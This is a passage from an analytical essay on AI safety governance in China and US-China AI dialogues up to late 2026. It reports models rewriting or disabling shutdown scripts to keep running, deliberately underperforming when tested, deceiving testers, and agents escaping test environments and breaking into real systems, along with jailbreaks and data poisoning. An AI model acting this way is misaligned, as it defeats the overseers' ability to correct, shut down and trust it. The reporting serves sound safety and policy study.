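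Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, passes ideas between this group and people abroad. Tse was previously affiliated with a centre for AI governance at Oxford. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write the first International AI Safety Report. Concordia AI also tests models, advises companies and publishes an English newsletter on Chinese policy.

After Britain and the United States founded safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups wanted to run a Chinese one. Rival bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. The government avoided choosing among them. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) opened in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the government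 research institute CAICT, and its phone number and address are Tsinghua's.

The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety. One member, a body under the industry ministry that also coordinates the semiconductor association, has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that this member may be there to represent the development side.

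CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse biological, chemical or nuclear materials (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). Andrew Yao, one of CnAISDA's founders and China's only Turing Award winner, had told the same conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

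Singer and colleagues point out that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese network was therefore closer to the original purpose of such institutes than some of its democratic counterparts, although it had less power to examine AI models than the British institute did.

### Promises and thresholds

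In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments, promising to test their models for dangers. Companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese company had yet fulfilled the promises it made at the Seoul summit, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too.

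The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found a result that it could match to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had one by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. Nine in 857 is very few, even though the companies may have run tests privately and a count that goes back to 2021 includes many models too weak to need much testing.

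In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI for managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The framework explains in more detail how a developer should respond to a bad result. It sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks a risk nobody should tolerate.

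| Test result | Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Below the yellow line | Green | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Between the lines | Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and restrict how people can use it |
| Above the red line | Red | Suspend development, release or both |

The researchers tested recent models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, deception, self-replication and secret cooperation between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception. In later tests, the laboratory found that corrupting 1% to 5% of the data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

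The laboratory's guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that developers should keep capability and safety in balance, along the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis. This is a useful slogan, but applying it as a law would require measuring both in the same unit, and nobody knows how to weigh a model's honesty against its knowledge of chemistry. The thresholds are more practical, but the laboratory builds models itself and cannot make other developers stop at its red lines.

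### Three versions of the official framework

The Chinese government's fullest statement on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The table compares the three versions on loss of control. It draws on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) for the first two versions and on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

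| Version | What might happen, or already has | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | A future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | First explicit loss-of-control scenario |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then obtain resources, copy itself and seek power | New principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
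| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into real systems | Present cases, and a warning about AI that improves itself |

The first two versions describe a possible future in terms familiar from Bostrom and Good. Version 3.0 also lists such behaviour among the technical faults of existing models, next to hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Its examples are models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and models that deliberately performed badly when they detected that they were being tested. These behaviours do not require self-awareness, which was part of the scenario in 1.0 and in the Chinese paper of 2021.

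The drafters attribute these cases to industry reports, many of them probably foreign. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. But a month later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese regulators can no longer treat such incidents as a foreign problem.

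The preface to 3.0 says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed their control. This is essentially Good's intelligence explosion, and it appears in a document prepared under the guidance of the Chinese internet regulator. The document also calls for international norms on catastrophic risks and prompt action against threats to human survival.

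They also call AI innovation and development the "first priority". They count foreign export controls as a threat to supply chain safety, though an American reader would probably consider those controls a safety measure.

The framework is guidance, so companies can legally ignore it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in the Chinese state television report *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026), compared it to a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. He also expected customers to place more trust in companies that follow it. That gives companies a reason to fix faults customers can see, such as invented answers, but hardly anyone will choose a chatbot because engineers can switch it off.

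The regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. These direct developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and reserve final decisions for users. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a 90-page report from a standards body that covers 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. China still has no general AI law. *AI Safety in China #23* explains that a clause on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. A new standard for AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly.

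### Counting papers and measuring risk

Chinese research on frontier safety is growing quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier edition of Concordia AI's regular report, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over half a year, many of them from 11 research groups. Concordia AI, which released a new edition in July 2026, has counted 57 papers for April 2026, compared with about 36 for June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April count is almost four times the monthly figure from two years earlier, though one month may be unusual, and Chinese researchers now publish more about AI of every kind. Most of the groups are at universities, and nobody has good figures for the money available to independent researchers.

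Concordia AI also runs China's first independent platform for monitoring catastrophic risks from AI. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes its launch in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Testers score each model on capability, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw, and on safety, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Models that are capable but poorly protected get a high risk index.

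The platform focuses on models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, B scores 70 and 50, and C scores 60 and 70. C is left off the list because A is more capable and less safe. B stays on the list because A, though more capable, is safer. In the first results, most of the models on this list were reasoning models, which had become much more capable than others without becoming any safer.

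During the year before that first report, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Risk indices for the GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell, except on loss of control, where the report did not find the same decline.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is plausible, since it is easier to train a model to refuse questions about poisons than to be honest when nobody is checking. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain part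 of the rise. A severalfold rise in an index also does not mean that a catastrophe has become several times as likely.

Loss of control is the hardest of the four to measure. The first report used honesty as an early warning sign, because a model that lies about its abilities could also hide its intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. Testing honesty is sensible, but a perfectly honest model could still pursue a badly chosen goal.

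In a long report on AI safety, CAICT accepted that general AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China #24*). That ranking is reasonable if people can prepare quickly once the danger is closer, but if preparation takes ten years, a danger ten years away is already urgent. CAICT made the ranking before TC260 listed refusal to shut down among the faults of current models. CAICT has since added frontier risks to its own tests (*AI Safety in China #26*), but the tests are voluntary, and companies that take them can earn a certificate (*ChinAI #351*).

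### DeepSeek pays for a test

DeepSeek, which had stayed out of the renewed commitments, later commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models. The two companies agreed on the fee beforehand, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, compared the model with its predecessor, two Chinese rivals and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

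They found its dangerous abilities below those of the leading models in all five areas they tested. It could help a person find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biological tests. It had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself.

The shutdown test was less reassuring. Without guardrails (extra software that checks a model's inputs and outputs), the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to keep itself running. With guardrails, it still did so in 12%. These figures are uncertain because the model often recognised this kind of test. It may have behaved better because it knew it was being watched, or it may have treated the test as a puzzle and played along.

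Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. Customers of the guarded service get this protection, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the guardrails.

### Should the best models be open?

That difference matters more in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day the model led a well-known ranking for one kind of programming. The next day, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's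 *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). He also called for measures to prevent loss of control in the same speech.

Chinese developers argue that open weights help defenders, since security teams can inspect a model and adapt it to their work. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because the more restricted American models were less useful. This supports the developers' argument, but attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and American companies could also have solved the problem by giving trusted investigators special access.

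The reasons for openness are also commercial and political. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe openness as a response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders think has left the country about two years behind the United States. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that open models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and may win China some goodwill. It infers from the release of Kimi K3 and similar models that officials did not think the risk was unacceptable.

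The argument against open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can correct it or turn the model off. If 10,000 people have copied the file, the company can only ask them to delete it. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework acknowledges that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect the rules their makers set. Both criticisms are fair, but having no safeguard is worse for a user than having one that is hard to inspect.

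Cheung and Wang expect the government to settle on three tiers. Companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The last tier would be difficult to enforce if thousands of people in China could download the weights, since any one of them could send the file abroad. The middle tier makes more sense because the review happens before release, when a model can still be withheld.

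Some companies have become more cautious. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.AI was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October it reported that Moonshot was limiting the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. The October issue also discussed new Chinese export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not expect to end open-weight releases.

### Sincere concern or state control?

People who believe that Chinese leaders are worried about AI can quote many of them, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng Yi told the Security Council that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind. MIRI, the institute that Soares runs, wants governments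 to jointly stop the race to superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding willing partners. A collection of encouraging quotations also cannot show how often the same officials said something else.

Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and reached a more cautious conclusion. They think the experts behind CnAISDA genuinely fear a catastrophe, but that the Party supports the network largely because it wants a place in international discussions.

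Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks political control comes first in Chinese AI regulation. A company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration and meet the regulator's standards before launching it in China. Under a standard in force since November 2025, developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. Some of the questions concern dangers that would worry people anywhere. But in a set of sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and an artwork can count as extremism.

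Colville is clearly right about what the government enforces, but, as with the companies' pledge, an interest in censorship does not rule out other worries. The Party may even have more reason than most to dislike a system that ignores instructions. An interest in censorship also does not explain why TC260 would warn Chinese engineers, in Chinese, about models that disable their shutdown scripts.

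Competition with the United States explains more. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump objected that limits on AI would benefit only China. Each government suspected that a slowdown would help the other, and they cannot both be right. Chinese officials may sincerely worry about losing control of AI, but their reaction shows that this worry is not yet strong enough to overcome their distrust of the United States.

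The wording of official texts is better evidence of the experts' influence. In the translation MIRI quotes, Xi called in July 2026 for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Almost the same sentence appeared two months later in TC260's principle on preventing loss of control, so TC260 very probably copied Xi. The quoted words also closely match the norms that Xue's committee wrote in 2021, five years before Xi used them. It is less certain that Xi's speechwriters took the words from the committee, because "under human control" is a common phrase.

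Influencing the wording of policy is easier than influencing the rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, found that academic debates seemed to have little effect on policy and that the regulator was in no hurry to make new binding laws. According to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), the government began developing a testing benchmark in July 2026 that addresses problems such as leaked data and hallucinations, which are real but very different from Yao's concern about a more powerful species.

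Even so, the companies are under growing pressure. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that they are finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, and DeepSeek's decision to pay for a test it could not veto supports her. The most reasonable conclusion is that the experts' concern is sincere and has reached the leadership, which still ranks it below growth and political control. The leadership would show stronger concern if it gave something up for safety, for example by stopping the release of a popular open model because it resists being shut down. For now, a Chinese company must satisfy the regulator about political content before it launches a chatbot, while outside tests for loss of control, like the one DeepSeek commissioned, remain voluntary.

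## Scientific and official dialogues with China, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of private meetings on AI and national security. Former officials and academics took part, but neither government sent a delegation. Diplomats call this a Track 2 dialogue. In Track 1, governments talk to each other, and in Track 1.5, officials join outside experts, usually without speaking for their governments. Only Track 1 talks can commit a country to anything, but the diplomats in them have instructions and can seldom try out an idea to see how the other side reacts.

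Scientists who worry about AI often take the Pugwash conferences as their model. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, to discuss nuclear weapons. They kept meeting and briefed their own governments afterwards. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismometers that would detect secret underground tests with fewer foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow alongside the stations, so their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, which made the seismometers unnecessary.

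Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear testing, because seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while a company can train a dangerous model in a building that looks like any other data centre.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest imitation of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, convened the first at a country house near Oxford in October 2023. Participants publish a short statement after each meeting.

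| Meeting | Main requests or subject |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of models above a capability threshold, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on emergency preparedness, evidence of safety from developers, and international funds for research on safety and verification |
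| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before release, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | The misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons |

The Beijing statement, which Geoffrey Hinton also signed, is the most specific. Under its red lines, no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
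2. unduly increase its own power and influence
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
4. carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines

The fifth is the most important, because tests for the others don't work if a system can hide what it can do. The second is the hardest to apply, since people would have to agree on how much power is undue. The fourth needs a figure for how much damage counts as serious. Without one, nobody could have said whether OpenAI's agents crossed it when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

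The subject of the London meeting is easier for rival governments to discuss. Neither wants terrorists to have a biological weapon, and both can work to prevent that without admitting that their own companies might lose control of a model. But safeguards against terrorists would not stop a system that misleads its designers, so the London agenda leaves out much of what worried the scientists in Beijing.

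### Bletchley, the safety report and Singapore

China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first AI safety summit, on 1 November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories warned of catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. The British hosts had invited China despite objections from some British politicians, but they left it out of the second day, when a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing models before release.

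The scientists had published their Oxford statement the day before the summit. Diplomats must have negotiated most of the declaration by then, so the statement itself can hardly have influenced it, although some of the scientists may have made the same points to officials in private.

The Bletchley summit led to Bengio's International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to an advisory panel. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Governments do not approve the text line by line, the way they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. This makes it easier for them to take part, but also to ignore the findings.

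In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin helped organise the meeting, and participants came from American companies as well as Chinese universities. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The participants looked for work that competitors would share out of self-interest. Rival aircraft makers, for example, all benefit from knowing why a plane crashed, because frightened passengers avoid every airline. AI companies may likewise all benefit from a method for detecting deception in a model, but a company might keep a safety technique to itself if it also makes the model more useful.

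China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal in July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue published its statement, and suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. He was particularly concerned that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Poorer countries have good reason to like this proposal, but a large organisation could do little about the most capable models unless the United States joined.

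### From Geneva to New York

The official talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in California in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. The Chinese government also reported that its delegation had objected to American restrictions.

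In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding does not cover the information used to make that decision. A president could still have only a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. Villani's judge, who must defend every decision to overrule a program, has more time to think.

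The two governments then stopped discussing AI risk formally. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the freeze ended when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue without giving its subject, but Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen.

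On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). They discussed AI during the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI. It was the first only within the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

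The advantage of including AI in trade talks is that Bessent and He have their presidents' trust and can make deals. The disadvantage is that either side could use cooperation on safety as leverage. A Chinese negotiator could offer it in return for chips, and an American could withhold it over rare earths.

Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state hackers, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's managers rather than on the agents, and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. His view of liability is sensible and close to Veruggio's principle that makers are responsible for their robots, but he overlooks the companies' complaint that each would lose too much by slowing down alone.

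### One agreement with two names

Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI. On 25 and 26 September the governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which the table compares.

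| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The governments had not agreed to discuss machines far cleverer than people, although the American name for the dialogue suggests it. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, including ordinary chatbots. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "AI". The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows about it. But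 if an official one day needs to warn the other side about an actual superintelligence, the obvious word will already have another meaning.

Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what would be serious enough for an alert and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

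The channel could still be valuable because a malfunctioning AI system may look like a deliberate attack, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned in May, according to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter. Suppose American officials find an AI agent from China inside a power company's network and think there is a 30% chance that the Chinese government sent it. Suppose also that China would promptly report 80% of accidents and falsely report 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents.

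- If an alert arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%.
- If no alert arrives, it is 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

An alert therefore makes the Americans much less suspicious, but silence makes them twice as suspicious as before. That is dangerous if the Chinese government has said nothing only because the company responsible has not reported the incident or has not noticed it. If China also reported 80% of its deliberate attacks as accidents, an alert would leave the estimate at 30%. The channel works best if companies have to report incidents to their own governments quickly, and if a government that lies has something to lose.

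### The November round

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning at the summit that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. Back in Washington, Trump went further, saying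 that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

The most definite result concerns weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is much broader than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but looser, because a general who presses a button to approve 1,000 targets chosen by a program is involved, and nobody has said how large an operation must be to count as major. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

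It is doubtful whether the dialogue itself took place in November. The presidents discussed its subjects, but there seems to be no public report of a separate session where officials exchanged testing methods. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for Caixin dated 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or counted the summit as the round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

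Abiri proposed that the next round address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, noting that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

### Did the scientists influence the governments?

Some of the scientists' requests resemble later official texts, but most of these ideas were already common. The table compares the main ones.

| Idea in official texts | Possible source among the scientists | Other possible sources | Influence |
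|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | None of the five red lines covers it | The United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in 2022 | Unlikely |
| AI that copies itself and seeks power, in China's safety framework (2024–2025) | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Bostrom and other English-language authors | Plausible |
| Incident channel (2026) | Venice proposal on emergencies, September 2024 | The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 | Possible |
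| Exchange of testing methods (2026) | Venice and Shanghai statements | Companies and safety institutes already test models | Possible |
| Keeping AI from non-state actors (2026) | Beijing red line on weapons | Decades of policy on nuclear and biological weapons | Weak |

The Chinese framework is the strongest case for the dialogues having influenced policy. Its first version appeared six months after the Beijing red lines, and Xue Lan, who took part in the dialogues, also advised the Chinese government. But he and his colleagues had called for human control of AI in 2021, before the dialogues began. The dialogues may have helped Chinese experts repeat at home what they already believed, with the added authority of Hinton and Bengio. That effect would be real but hard to detect by comparing texts.

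The incident channel is closer to what Xiao proposed than to the Venice statement. In May 2026 she thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow steps, including technical exchanges on evaluating safety and a way to communicate about incidents. The governments agreed to the incident channel in September, and Bessent announced the technical exchanges in November. Xiao's centre at Tsinghua has been meeting Brookings since 2019, so Track 2 talks may deserve some credit. But most people would think first of a hotline when two nuclear powers worry about accidents, and American reporters were calling the channel a "red telephone" before the agreement was signed.

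The evidence is firmer for the International AI Safety Report. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, a 13 May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, cites the report as evidence that AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. But the essay's authors may have already wanted cooperation and then looked for support.

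The scientists' most expensive request, spending a third of research budgets on safety, had no visible effect. Neither government's account of the September agreement mentions it. Governments adopted the ideas that required little of them, which they would have done without the scientists.

### The case against the talks

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the strongest case against expecting much from official talks. Writing before the Beijing summit, he accepted that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But he argued that China's leaders fear falling behind the United States more than they fear terrorists, and that they use safety talks to seek better technology. He also argued that China has a poor record on arms control and that nobody could verify an agreement on AI.

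He therefore recommended limiting talks to safety and combining them with "maximum pressure". The United States would close the gaps in its chip controls and extend its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would fear being caught if it cheated.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. The Chinese delegation did use the Geneva talks to complain about chips, and no agreement since then limits what Chinese companies may build. But these agreements don't restrict American companies either. McGuire blames China for the lack of binding rules, although Trump says openly that he does not want them.

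The history he relies on gives his remedy less support. He says that nuclear talks with the Soviet Union achieved nothing until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons throughout those years, and was the only country that had them in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba partly because it was behind. The first treaty to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when they were close to parity. This suggests that a large lead may push the weaker side to take risks rather than negotiate.

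Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai made a similar point in May. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, she argued that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She wanted exchanges on testing methods and incidents, but said China would not accept standards that the United States had set alone. Her colleague in Beijing, Sun Chenghao, wanted to add detailed controls to the nuclear understanding and extend it to Russia, Britain and France. Russia would be the important addition, because Britain and France had already made their promise.

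The Chinese government has answered such criticism mostly in general terms. It called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Its ambassador in Washington said, by analogy, that drivers should check the brakes before setting off. Neither remark addresses McGuire's point about verification, which is the hardest to answer. The kind of research the scientists requested in Venice might eventually help, for example by letting inspectors confirm what a data centre is doing without seeing the model inside it.

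The Trump administration has followed about half of McGuire's advice. It tightened the chip controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But the administration also put the AI talks under the officials who negotiate tariffs, which makes it harder to keep safety separate from trade. Xi still met Trump after the new restrictions, so pressure does not necessarily end the talks, but it has not yet produced the concessions McGuire hoped for.

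He also predicted that the two countries would not give up the advantages of AI in any military field except nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military operations is at most a weak counterexample. A human can be "involved" in almost any operation, so neither army has clearly given anything up.
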